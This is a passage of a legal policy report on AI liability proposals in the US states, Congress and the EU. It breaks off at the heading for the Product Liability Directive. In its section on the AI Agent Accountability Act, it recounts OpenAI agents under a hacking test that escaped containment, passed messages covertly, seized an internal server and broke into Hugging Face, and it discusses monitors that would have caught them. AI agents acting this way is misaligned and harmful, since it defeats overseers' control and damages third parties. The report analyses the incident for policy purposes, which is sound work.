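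Developers could try to pass the cost to their customers by contract. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a major AI provider whose updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The ARCH Act would void any clause requiring anyone but another frontier developer to cover a frontier developer's liability under the Act. It would also override terms of service that force victims into arbitration or limit what they can recover. Frontier developers could still divide the risk among themselves, as BP and its drilling contractors did.

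### Five years of liability for open weights

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download, alter and run the model. For five years after release, the ARCH Act would hold such a developer strictly liable for all reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from the model or anything derived from it. If a developer published the weights in January 2027 and a stranger removed the safeguards and used the model to disable a power grid in 2029, the developer would have to pay for the damage. This clause would not cover a grid failure in March 2032, because the five years would have ended.

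Without such a rule, people harmed by a downloaded model might have nobody to sue who could pay. The rule also makes the developer consider before release a risk that it cannot reduce afterwards, because it cannot recall the copies. But a careful developer may have to pay for decisions made years later by people it has never dealt with. Since publishing weights usually earns little directly, some developers would probably stop, and researchers who use open models to study AI would lose access to those models.

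The clause leaves open whether the bill's general rule still applies after five years, which a legislature could settle in one sentence. The general rule has no five-year limit, and its chain of development expressly includes companies that release weights, so a victim of the 2032 blackout could argue that it still applied. The developer would reply that a specific five-year limit makes no sense if victims can ignore it.

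### No cap and no compulsory insurance

The ARCH Act does not cap a developer's liability or require it to buy insurance or contribute to a fund. The institute argues that a single failure could cause more harm than any victim, deployer or insurer could absorb. If so, the developer might not be able to absorb it either, and the bill does not provide another source of money. Its one relevant safeguard is that it also covers affiliates that share day-to-day management of AI development, so a rich company could not escape liability by training its models through a subsidiary with few assets.

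The state's attorney general could also seek penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no such limit in infrastructure cases. It is unclear what would count as a violation, since the bill makes companies pay for harm but does not forbid them to develop or release anything. If the developer could not pay everyone, the state might compete with victims for the developer's assets.

### Rhode Island's comparison with a human

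H8052, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), would have applied to injuries of any size and to any AI system. Representative Carson and three colleagues introduced it in February. It revised H5224, which protected only people who were not using the model and set thresholds for computing power and cost. H8052 dropped all of these limits.

The bill treated an AI system somewhat like an employee. If the system injured someone through conduct that would have been negligence, an intentional tort or a crime by a sane adult, the developer would have been liable, however careful it had been. For example, a business might tell an AI agent to collect market prices, and the agent might break into a competitor's server and destroy its records. The developer would have to pay for the lost records because a human who did the same thing would have committed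 a crime.

Intentional torts depend on the wrongdoer's mental state. H8052 would have let courts presume that an AI system had the mental state a person would have had in doing the same thing. The developer could try to rebut the presumption, but not by arguing that AI systems have no mental states.

The strict rule did not apply if the system's user intended the conduct or negligently caused it. The widow would gain nothing from this rule, because the attacker intended to get the model's help. The ARCH Act would help her much more. H8052 was better suited to cases where an AI agent did something nobody had asked for.

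The bill also gave developers an "absolute defense" if the system had met the standard of care for humans who perform the same function. Under H5224, this defence covered only strict liability claims. H8052 extended it to claims under the common law and existing statutes, which could have weakened the widow's case. Her best evidence is the two unread flags, which show a failure in the company's monitoring. But if the developer showed that a reasonable human tutor would have answered the same chemistry questions, it could argue that she had no negligence claim, despite that failure. Her lawyers could point out that the defence applies to a "covered model", a term H8052 kept from the earlier bill but did not define.

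A second defence covered a "capabilities failure", in which the system did less than its user expected but did nothing that would be wrongful for a human. An example would be an AI bookkeeper that missed an error any competent human bookkeeper might miss.

### The objections in Rhode Island

TechNet (2026), a national network of technology companies, told the House Judiciary Committee that strict liability removes the incentive to invest in safety. In Shavell's model, strict liability creates that incentive when a developer pays for all the harm it causes. TechNet's objection is stronger if the developer expects to pay for only part of the harm.

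TechNet also argued that the law normally reserves strict liability for inherently dangerous activities, not general-purpose technology. However, employers are strictly liable for their employees' torts in every line of work, and H8052 is closer to that rule. Strict liability for a new technology also has a precedent. *Product liability*, an editorial in the newspaper DT Next that favours holding AI companies to a higher standard, cites the law professor Bryan Choi's point that lawmakers imposed strict liability on early aviation.

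The objection about small developers and open models is much stronger. H8052 defined a developer as anyone who trained or fine-tuned an AI system, which would include a student who fine-tuned a free model and published it. TechNet warned that such a person could be liable for a stranger's use of the model. The bill would have protected the student if the stranger had been careless, but not if the stranger had taken reasonable care and the model had still done something wrongful. Restoring the thresholds from H5224 would have solved most of this problem.

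TechNet called the presumption about mental states an unworkable fiction, because AI systems produce outputs from statistical patterns and do not intend anything. The bill's test depended only on what a person would have intended, so that a developer could not avoid liability for an AI agent's theft by arguing that software cannot intend to steal. But if a developer cannot rebut the presumption by showing that an AI system has no mind, it is hard to see what evidence could.

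The comparison with humans also has limits. TechNet argued that nobody has defined a human standard of care for a general-purpose model across all its uses. A court would need only the standard for the task that went wrong. It could identify one for driving or bookkeeping, but this would be much harder for an agent that reviews a million lines of code in an hour, because no human does that.

TechNet's last objection was that it is exceptionally difficult to trace an injury to a particular decision in a model's development. Under H8052, a victim had the burden of proving that the system's conduct caused the injury, but did not have to trace it to such a decision. TechNet also wanted defences for reasonable care, state-of-the-art methods and compliance with safety frameworks. A reasonable care defence would have made liability depend on negligence again, although the developer would have had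 to prove that it was careful.

The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026), which represents 6,280 local businesses, objected that developers cannot see or control how deployers use their models. Deployers are often best placed to understand and monitor the risks of a particular use, so the coalition wanted each party to be responsible for the steps it controls. This argument is persuasive when a hospital ignores a known limit on a diagnostic model, but less so when the fault is in the model itself. The Future of Life Institute argues that developers use contracts to make smaller businesses responsible for frontier models that those businesses have little ability to test or fix. The coalition's principle could also leave its own members paying for harm that only the developer could have prevented.

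Rhode Island's H8052 did not pass in 2026 (Castro, 2026, *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn’t do — on AI*). Legislators did pass narrower AI measures, including rules for companion chatbots and limits on AI in mental health treatment.

### Bills based on product liability

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products under federal law. Two more senators joined them in March 2026, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. Lanphear, a lawyer at Reed Smith, writes that victims could sue for negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express promise, or a defect that made the system unreasonably dangerous. Only the last claim is strict liability, and it still requires a defect. The widow would have to show what was wrong with the model, but she would no longer have to argue that it is a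 product.

The harms covered include financial injury, reputational injury and highly offensive "distortion" of a person's behaviour. Because financial injury is covered, a restaurant that lost trade in a blackout might have a better claim than under current law. Breaking a relevant safety rule would automatically make the system defective with respect to the risks the rule was meant to prevent. Following the rule would be evidence in the developer's favour, but not conclusive.

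The AI LEAD Act would also be harsher on deployers than the ARCH Act. A deployer that substantially modified the system, or intentionally misused it and caused harm, would be liable as a developer. If the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the deployer could owe everything the developer would have owed. This would protect victims from an insolvent developer, but a small business could have to pay for a defect it could not have found.

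The bill would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm occurred before then, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee. That could help people already harmed but cannot make past conduct safer. States could pass stricter laws. Lanphear thought the bill was unlikely to pass in its original form.

Senator Marsha Blackburn included similar rules in the Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft she released in March 2026. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains that developers would face negligence, strict liability and warranty claims for physical, financial, reputational and psychological harm. A victim would have to show that a safer design was possible, unless the existing design was "manifestly unreasonable". Developers and deployers that both contributed to a harm would be jointly and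 severally liable. The draft would also repeal Section 230 after two years.

New Jersey's A5607 would go further than either federal text for the people it protects. The National Law Review reports that a chatbot provider would be liable for any injury a user suffers from using its chatbot, even if the provider had taken all reasonable care. The bill does not expressly require a defect, so on a literal reading, a user who burned his hand while following a chatbot's recipe could sue. A provider includes anyone who makes a chatbot available, so a shop with a customer-service chatbot could be liable too. But the strict rule protects only users, so it would help the parents in *Raine* but not the widow. Legislators introduced the bill on 5 October 2026, and it is now before the Assembly Appropriations Committee.

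MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* finds that some bills in other states would make developers and deployers jointly liable, while others would protect companies that follow recognised risk-management practices.

### The CLAIM Act draft

On 7 October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which concerns harm caused by AI agents. According to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, it would clarify developers' liability and make it easier for third parties to sue them. That aim matches the widow's needs better than the New Jersey bill does. But it does not necessarily require strict liability, since a legislature could also make lawsuits easier by establishing a duty to strangers or by making developers prove that they were careful.

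On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, according to *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026). A week earlier, Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy had announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes liability under the bill as depending on what developers knew or had reason to know.

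The main proposals differ as follows.

| Proposal | Trigger | Protected victims | Standard | Who pays | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, disruption of critical infrastructure or over $1 billion in property damage | Users and strangers | Strict liability | Frontier developers in the chain | Model bill; not enacted |
| Rhode Island H5224 (2025) | Injury from conduct that would be wrongful for a human; large models only | Non-users | Strict liability, with a human-standard defence | Developers of covered models | Not enacted |
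| Rhode Island H8052 (2026) | Injury from conduct that would be wrongful for a human; any AI system | Users and strangers | Strict liability, with a broader human-standard defence | Anyone who trained or fine-tuned the system | Failed |
| AI LEAD Act | Harm from an AI system, including financial harm | Users and strangers | Negligence, warranty, or strict liability for a dangerous defect | Developers; deployers in some cases | Pending in the Senate |
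| Blackburn draft | Physical, financial, reputational or psychological harm | People harmed by AI systems | Negligence, warranty or strict liability | Developers; deployers that modify or misuse a system | Discussion draft |
| New Jersey A5607 | Any injury from using a chatbot | Users | Liability despite all reasonable care | Chatbot providers, including some deployers | In an Assembly committee |
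| CLAIM Act | Harm caused by AI agents | Third parties | Easier suits against developers | Developers | Discussion draft |

### Prospects after the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). So far, the incoming committee leaders have mostly promised investigations, and the party has not agreed on who should handle AI legislation. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a special panel on AI. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one because it would take work away from their committees. Trahan sits on the Energy and Commerce Committee, so the outcome could affect how quickly her draft moves.

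The AI LEAD Act and other pending bills will lapse if they have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. President Trump could veto a new version. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each house, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so Democrats would need dozens of Republicans. Liability bills may attract more Republicans than other AI legislation would, since Hawley and Blackburn are Republicans and the Trump administration prefers liability to new safety rules. But Bessent and Sacks were defending existing liability laws, not stricter ones.

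States may act sooner, according to Lau and colleagues. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments and now hold 30 governorships. They also won the attorney general's office in five more states, which matters for the ARCH Act because the act relies on both attorneys general and victims to bring cases.

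## What changes when liability depends on what the developer knew?

Under most of the bills described so far, liability depends on how much harm an AI system did or on whether it was defective. Under the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026, liability would depend partly on what a company knew about its agents. The bill has not passed, but there are similar rules and proposals elsewhere. An oil company can lose its liability cap through gross negligence, for example, and an Illinois proposal would protect some AI developers only if they were not reckless.

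Rules like these spare a company that had no warning of a danger. They can also reward a company that avoided finding out.

### From "should have known" to wilful misconduct

Suppose again that a valve at the chlorine plant is badly corroded. A manager who has read the engineers' report has actual knowledge of the corrosion. Managers rarely admit in court that they knew, so victims usually prove it with emails, meeting notes and testimony.

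The Restatement (Second) of Torts distinguishes two weaker standards that lawyers often confuse. A person has "reason to know" a fact if he already has information from which a reasonable person would infer it. He "should know" a fact if a reasonably careful person in his position would have found it out, so only this second standard includes a duty to investigate. A manager who smells chlorine beside the valve every morning has reason to know that it leaks. If there is no smell but a routine inspection would have revealed the corrosion, he should have known about it.

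In the widow's case, the developer's software flagged the attacker twice, but no employee read the flags. If the law required actual knowledge, the developer could argue that nobody at the company knew about them. If "reason to know" were enough, the widow could reply that the warning was in the company's system. Had an employee read the flags, she would have had proof of actual knowledge, so a test that requires it leaves the developer better off because its employees didn't read them.

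Courts can partly close this gap by treating wilful blindness as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court required that the defendant both believed a fact was probably true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. An executive who told staff not to open the flags because of what they might find would probably meet this test, but one who merely failed to hire enough reviewers probably would not.

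Recklessness requires deciding to go ahead despite a serious risk, and states disagree on whether the defendant must have known of the risk or whether an obvious risk is enough. Wilful misconduct is usually worse, but its meaning varies even more. California courts have required that the defendant knew injury was probable, not just possible, and consciously failed to prevent it. They sometimes accept constructive knowledge, meaning that the defendant should have known. The PREP Act requires intent to achieve a wrongful purpose. If an AI statute used "wilful misconduct" without defining it, judges would have to choose between very different tests.

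### How a company knows something

Courts generally attribute an employee's knowledge to the company when the information matters to the employee's job. If a security analyst reads an alert, its contents count as the company's knowledge, even if she tells nobody. But if a canteen cook overhears two engineers discussing the alert, what the cook learns probably isn't attributed to the company.

It is harder to establish what a developer knew when each employee knows only some of the facts. One team might know that a model can break into servers, while another knows that the test environment has a route to the internet. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury add together what a bank's employees knew. Another federal appeals court rejected that approach in *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), a case about false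 claims for government money, because adding up innocent people's knowledge could make a company liable for something close to carelessness. A large AI developer with many separate teams would much prefer the second approach.

Punitive damages often require knowledge by senior people in the company. In California, an officer, director or managing agent must generally have committed, authorised or approved the misconduct, so an analyst's recklessness is not enough.

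### Tests and reports as evidence

AI developers produce a lot of evidence of what they knew. They test their models for dangerous abilities and publish many of the results in documents called system cards. A victim can generally use a company's own statements against it, so a system card that reports strong hacking skills helps prove that the developer knew about them. The developer can use the same document to show that it looked for the danger and responded to it.

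Victims can also demand unpublished evaluations, staff messages and incident reports once a case is under way. Confidential communications with lawyers are usually exempt, but the underlying facts are not. Hiring an investigator through a law firm may not keep the investigator's report confidential. In 2020, a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach because the bank would have commissioned a similar report anyway.

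Under federal evidence rules, a plaintiff cannot use a company's later safety improvement to prove that the company was negligent, although she can use it to rebut a claim that the improvement was impossible. Many courts do not extend this protection to the investigation that led to the improvement, so a frank report on what went wrong can become evidence in court.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

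The day before the announcement, Hawley chaired a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified that the need to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws, which legislators wrote with human offenders in mind. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Ohm saw a place for criminal law but also urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable.

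The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, generally requires intentional or knowing conduct, and private victims can sue under it if they lose at least $5,000, as Dickinson Wright explains. If an AI agent breaks into a server because that is the quickest way to finish a task, there may be no human who intended the break-in.

The new bill would extend the hacking law to operators and developers of AI agents, and one company can be both. As MeriTalk describes it, operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss. Developers would be liable for omitting reasonable safeguards if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent was able to hack.

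Each test would carry both civil and criminal liability. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop violations. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Hawley had outlined a sharper division before the announcement, with civil liability for reckless design or deployment and criminal charges for companies that knew what their agents could do and omitted reasonable safeguards. In the announced version, "reason to know" would apparently be enough for a crime as well, which is a low threshold for an offence that Murphy wants executives to face prison for.

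Much depends on the exact wording, and three points could change the outcome of a case.

The first question is whose recklessness counts. If the word describes the AI agent, a court would have to decide what recklessness means for software, a problem that Rhode Island's failed bill tried to solve with a presumed mental state. If it describes the operator, as Hawley's outline suggests, the test is familiar. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), an account from Taiwan, describes a third version, in which the operator must know that its agent will recklessly cause damage, something few operators would ever know.

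The developer's test has a similar problem. "Reason to know" covers only information the developer already has, but 葉 uses a Chinese phrase closer to "should have known", which would require the developer to look for more.

Finally, the existing hacking law bars civil claims for the negligent design of software. Omitting reasonable safeguards sounds much like negligent design, so Congress would have to amend that provision or make clear that it does not apply.

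The bill covers only hacking, so it would not help the widow. It also doesn't separate harms by severity, so the same tests would apply to a $5,000 loss and a $5 billion one.

### What OpenAI's staff knew before the Hugging Face breach

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is useful for showing how these rules would work in a similar case, because OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of it. The bill could not make anyone criminally liable for the breach itself, since the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, and courts presume that new civil liability applies only to later conduct.

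OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents in an isolated environment and switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect their full abilities. The agents escaped by exploiting previously unknown software flaws and searched other companies' systems for answers to the test. The table is based on the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date | Event | What staff knew, by OpenAI's account |
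|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchange messages through a shared internal server and reach the internet without permission | An internal team saw instances of both |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert | Responders traced the activity to a hacking test and found the improvised message board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders investigate a crash of the shared server | They found that agents had taken administrator control of it; leaders did not grasp the significance of the messages |
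| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | Staff had blocked the routes they knew about |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Staff had not yet detected the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads to an investigation | Staff connected OpenAI's agents to the breach |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face had found no evidence that the intruders had tampered with public models. OpenAI later established that its agents had run code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

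### Applying the Act's tests

OpenAI built and ran the agents, so both tests would apply. The easiest element to prove is that OpenAI had reason to know its models could hack, because it was running a test designed to measure that ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, which means that each of the other 700 had been answered correctly by at least one model. The agents had also taken over one of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI could argue that skill at test problems is different from the ability to escape a secure environment, but that would be much harder to argue for the period after 5 July.

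It is much less clear whether OpenAI's safeguards were reasonable. It had isolated the agents, tested the environment and, after the July crash, closed the routes it had found. But it already had a system that monitored models' written reasoning, and did not run it on these tests. OpenAI has since found that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That is strong evidence that monitoring could work, but it doesn't prove that the monitors available in July would have caught the agents, because OpenAI has since used hindsight to improve them. A court would want to examine the earlier version and an estimate of what it would have cost to run.

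Under the operator's test, OpenAI plainly ran the agents knowingly, so the dispute would be about recklessness. Hugging Face would focus on the decision to resume testing on 7 July, two days after responders confirmed that agents could seize control of a server. OpenAI would reply that it did not disregard the problem, because staff fixed the flaws they knew of before resuming. OpenAI has also conceded that some early signals should have led to an earlier response. That concession supports a claim of negligence more than one of recklessness, since people can miss the significance of a warning without consciously ignoring it.

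The state of mind of particular employees would matter most. A court would need to know:

- whether the team that noticed the problem in May told anyone responsible for security;
- why on-call staff thought the test could continue on 27 June, and whether anyone disagreed;
- who approved the restart, and whether that person knew about the message board;
- whether anyone had proposed monitoring these tests earlier, and why it had not happened.

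The case for recklessness would be much stronger if one person knew about the earlier escapes, the seizure of the server and the lack of monitoring, and still approved the restart. If three teams each knew one of those facts, the result could depend on whether the court combined their knowledge.

Hugging Face would also have to show that the omission caused the breach. In July the agents used a different flaw from the ones staff had just blocked, so better repairs on 5 July might not have stopped them, but keeping the tests on hold would have. Proving the $5,000 loss should be easy, because the hacking law counts the reasonable cost of investigating an intrusion and restoring systems.

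The two companies may never have this argument. Hugging Face's chief executive praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, and OpenAI is contesting the case.

### The reward for not looking

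The main objection to knowledge standards is that a company can avoid liability by not investigating the risks. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model can break into hospital networks, and a $200,000 test would show whether it can. If the model has this ability and the developer does nothing, there is a 1% chance of an attack that does $1 billion of damage. A $4 million safeguard would prevent the attack.

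The test is worth running. Without it, the expected harm is $1 million. With it, the developer spends $200,000 and has a 10% chance of needing the safeguard, for a total expected cost of $600,000. But if liability requires actual knowledge, a developer that never runs the test owes nothing and saves $600,000.

Ramakrishnan argues that any liability after the fact, not only liability based on knowledge, can discourage developers from investigating and revealing risks. A developer can cite thorough testing as proof of reasonable care, but the testing also creates documents that help victims prove that the model caused their injuries and that the company knew of the danger, which may lead to punitive damages. A company that gets a worrying result therefore has a reason not to examine it closely or commission a second test. Manufacturers of toxic substances have long faced the same incentives.

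He thinks the problem is worse for AI, for two reasons. Regulators can require chemical and car companies to test and report, which offsets the temptation to stay ignorant, but AI developers face no comparable regulation. Society also depends on AI developers to discover the risks, because those companies have most of the expertise and the newest models.

The monitoring gap at OpenAI shows how this could work, though there is no evidence that fear of lawsuits caused it. Monitoring the July tests might have prevented the breach. But it would also have produced alerts, and an alert that staff dismissed would have been the best evidence of recklessness.

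OpenAI's later conduct is some evidence against the objection. It published a timeline that would help a plaintiff, despite the risk of lawsuits. But it had little chance of hiding its involvement, since Hugging Face had already announced the breach and its investigators had found traces of OpenAI's systems. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was under significant pressure to share what it had learned. A company that discovered a dangerous ability nobody else knew about would face less pressure to disclose it, and would have more to lose if the eventual harm ran to billions of dollars.

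### Can the law make companies look?

The simplest reply is to change the wording. A "should have known" rule treats a developer that skipped a test any careful company would have run as if it had seen the result. In the hospital example, a developer that did not test would expect to owe $1 million, so it would pay the $600,000. A "reason to know" rule is weaker because it has little effect until the first warning signs appear. It would have mattered at OpenAI after May, when staff had seen agents on the internet, but it gives a company no reason to set up the monitoring that reveals such signs.

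A "should have known" standard works only if a court can tell which tests a careful developer would have run. A new kind of danger may have no established test. A legislature could instead set testing requirements in advance. At the September hearing, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, recommended mandatory evaluations during development and internal use. Rules that required testing only before public release would not have covered the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach, a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

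Ramakrishnan suggests using damages to enforce such duties. A developer that lost a lawsuit would owe extra damages if it had failed to take reasonable measures to discover and disclose the incident, or had not hired competent independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors and officers who had not hired outside investigators could be personally liable. The extra damages would give developers a financial reason to investigate, and personal liability would still matter to executives if the company was bankrupt. But a developer would owe the extra damages only if it lost, so one that expects victims to have trouble proving causation may still prefer not to know. Ramakrishnan doubts that these measures would be enough, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and let independent parties check.

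Protected reporting is meant to encourage developers to disclose what they know by limiting how their reports can be used in court. In aviation, plaintiffs seeking damages cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence, but they can still obtain the facts from other records. An AI statute could require developers to report confidentially to an agency and bar victims from using those reports to prove knowledge, while leaving the original logs and messages available. If the statute protected those records too, a company could keep its most damaging evidence out of court by attaching it to a report.

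After containment failures at several organisations, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI said voluntary reports were insufficient and called for mandatory reporting, with a power to investigate serious incidents (LawAI, 2026). Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a House bill that would require leading AI companies to report incidents. However, companies can only report incidents they have noticed. OpenAI could not have reported the breach on 13 July because it did not yet know that its agents were responsible.

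### Would strict liability remove the problem?

Under strict liability, which Ohm recommended to the senators, whether a developer must pay compensation doesn't depend on what it knew. In the hospital example, the developer would expect to owe $1 million if it skipped the test, whatever a court thought of that decision, so it would run the test. But if it expected to pay for only half of any harm, it would skip the test, because the $500,000 it expected to owe would be less than the $600,000 cost of testing and acting on the result.

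Ramakrishnan calls strict liability a partial solution at most. Evidence that a company knew of a danger would still expose it to punitive damages and might lead juries to award more for pain and suffering. Strict liability also makes evidence of causation more damaging to the company, because victims who can prove causation have little else to prove.

His example is a developer choosing between publishing a model's weights and running it on its own servers. The servers keep logs that could link the model to a cyberattack, while victims of an attack using a downloaded copy would have to guess which model was used. Either rule gives the developer a reason to choose the method that leaves less evidence. Negligence also discourages that choice, because a court might find it careless, but strict liability does not, because carelessness is irrelevant to it. A rule like the ARCH Act's five years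 of liability for open weights would not solve this problem, since victims would still have to prove which model the attacker had used.

The Hugging Face breach shows how much easier proof can be when the source is known. The table assumes state law allows each type of claim.

| What Hugging Face would have to prove | Recklessness | Strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity |
|---|---|---|
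| State of mind | Staff knew of a serious danger or, in some states, it was obvious | Nothing |
| Precautions | OpenAI could readily have reduced the risk and chose not to | Nothing about OpenAI's own choices |
| Causation | The reckless decision, such as the restart, led to the breach | Running the agents led to the breach |
| Main evidence | Alerts, staff messages and the approval to resume testing | Logs and credentials that link the agents to the intrusion |
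| Recoverable loss | Loss of a kind that the claim covers | Usually physical harm to people or property |
| Punitive damages | Possible, often only if senior staff were at fault | Only with separate proof of serious misconduct |

OpenAI has said that its agents carried out the intrusion, so under strict liability there would be almost no dispute over causation. Hugging Face would not need to find out who approved the restart or why. It might still recover nothing, because its known losses were copied data and the cost of dealing with the intrusion, not physical damage. Ramakrishnan notes that ordinary tort law offers no remedy when a model repeatedly enters a company's database and forces it to spend money on its defences, even though a human who did the same might violate the hacking law. The AI Agent Accountability Act requires proof about knowledge or safeguards, but it builds on a statute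 that covers those costs. For this incident, the fault-based bill could be worth more to the victim than strict liability under existing tort law.

Ramakrishnan prefers a rule between the two. If a model did something that would be a serious crime or intentional tort for a human, the victim could take a negligence claim to the jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. The developer could still defend itself by showing what precautions it took. Under this rule, Hugging Face would not have to search for a guilty employee, and OpenAI would have a reason to keep good records of its tests. Hugging Face would still need the court to recognise a duty to protect it from purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan also wants judges to recognise that duty when a model behaves like a human wrongdoer.

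## Why did Europe choose product liability over a strict tier for high-risk AI?

The European Union has also looked for a rule between ordinary negligence and full strict liability. In 2020, its Parliament asked for strict liability for high-risk AI. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, responded in 2022 with two milder proposals. One would have made fault easier to prove, and the other updated the rules on defective products. The product rules became law, but the Commission withdrew the fault proposal in 2025, so Europe ended up with product liability partly because the alternative was dropped.

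### A strict tier with a low cap

On 20 October 2020, the European Parliament voted 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions, to ask the Commission for a new law, and attached a draft. Its *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) focused on operators, the people or companies that control the risk of running an AI system and benefit from it, much as a car owner does. A company that continuously supplied and supported the technology could also count as an operator.

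Operators of high-risk systems would have been strictly liable and would have had to carry insurance. They could not have defended themselves by showing that they had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously. The law would have listed the high-risk systems, and the Commission would have reviewed the list at least every six months. Operators of other AI systems would have been liable only if they were at fault, but they would have had to prove that they were not at fault.

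The draft capped compensation under the strict tier at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and some financial losses. People harmed by the same operation of the same system would have had to share these amounts. If one operation killed 200 people, each family would have received €10,000. The draft's stated reason for the low ceiling was that the draft dealt with harm to a single person. For larger disasters, it encouraged member states to set up temporary compensation funds.

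The widow might have done better outside the strict tier. The draft defined high risk as the potential to cause harm at random, which fits a malfunctioning robot better than a chatbot that helps a murderer. For AI not on the high-risk list, the draft left the amount of compensation to national law and made the operator pay if a third party who interfered with the system had no money. The widow could have argued that the attacker interfered with the model when he got round its refusals.

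### Easier proof instead

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) considered strict liability and compulsory insurance for some kinds of AI, but postponed the question to a review five years after the new rules took effect. Its two main reasons were that countries had different legal traditions and that AI products that could endanger the general public were "not yet widely available". The second reason soon became outdated, because OpenAI released ChatGPT two months later.

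Business opposition also mattered. In the 233 responses to the Commission's public consultation, citizens, consumer groups and academic institutions strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance, but most businesses thought strict liability disproportionate. Businesses, especially small ones, were more supportive of easing the burden of proof, as long as victims still had to prove something.

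Suppose a company breached the EU's AI Act by training power-grid software on poor data, and the software cut off a hospital's electricity. The hospital would have had to prove the breach and show that the software's output caused the power cut. If the poor data had probably influenced that output, the court would have presumed that it had, unless the company proved otherwise. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, even before a lawsuit began. Businesses could have used these rules for any loss that national law recognised.

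The proposal would not have helped the widow, because it excluded cases in which an AI system only gave information or advice and a human then caused the harm. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) suggests that courts could have narrowed this exclusion by refusing to treat a decision as human if AI had substantially shaped it. That argument is stronger when a doctor copies a model's diagnosis than when a man had already decided to kill.

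### The withdrawal

In February 2025, the Commission announced plans to withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that countries would have applied the rules in different ways (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*). This objection has some force, because the proposal let each country define fault and keep rules more favourable to victims. Verfassungsblog adds that some of the proposal's main tests, such as whether proof was excessively difficult, were vague.

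The Parliament was divided. Axel Voss, who led its work on the proposal, called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake", Kroet reported. But the internal market committee considered the proposal premature and unnecessary, according to the Parliament's history of it, *AI liability directive*. The withdrawal became official in October 2025.

American pressure may have contributed. The announcement followed a summit in Paris at which Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation, but the timing alone does not prove that the Commission acted because of him. Tiemo Wölken, a German member of the European Parliament, later sued the Commission for documents about the decision.

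*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee, revived the case for a strict tier in July 2025. It recommended strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single operator responsible for each, similar to the channelling of nuclear liability. The study judged the Commission's original proposal worse than no legislation, according to MLex's *Strict liability for AI damages called for by EU Parliament study* (2025). It also found the new product liability rules insufficient for high-risk AI, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems*.

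Even this tier might miss many frontier models. Under the AI Act, whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on its use, such as screening job applicants or managing a power grid, so a general-purpose chatbot is not normally high-risk. In 2024, an earlier study for the Parliament had recommended extending the liability proposal to general-purpose AI.

### The new Product Liability Directive

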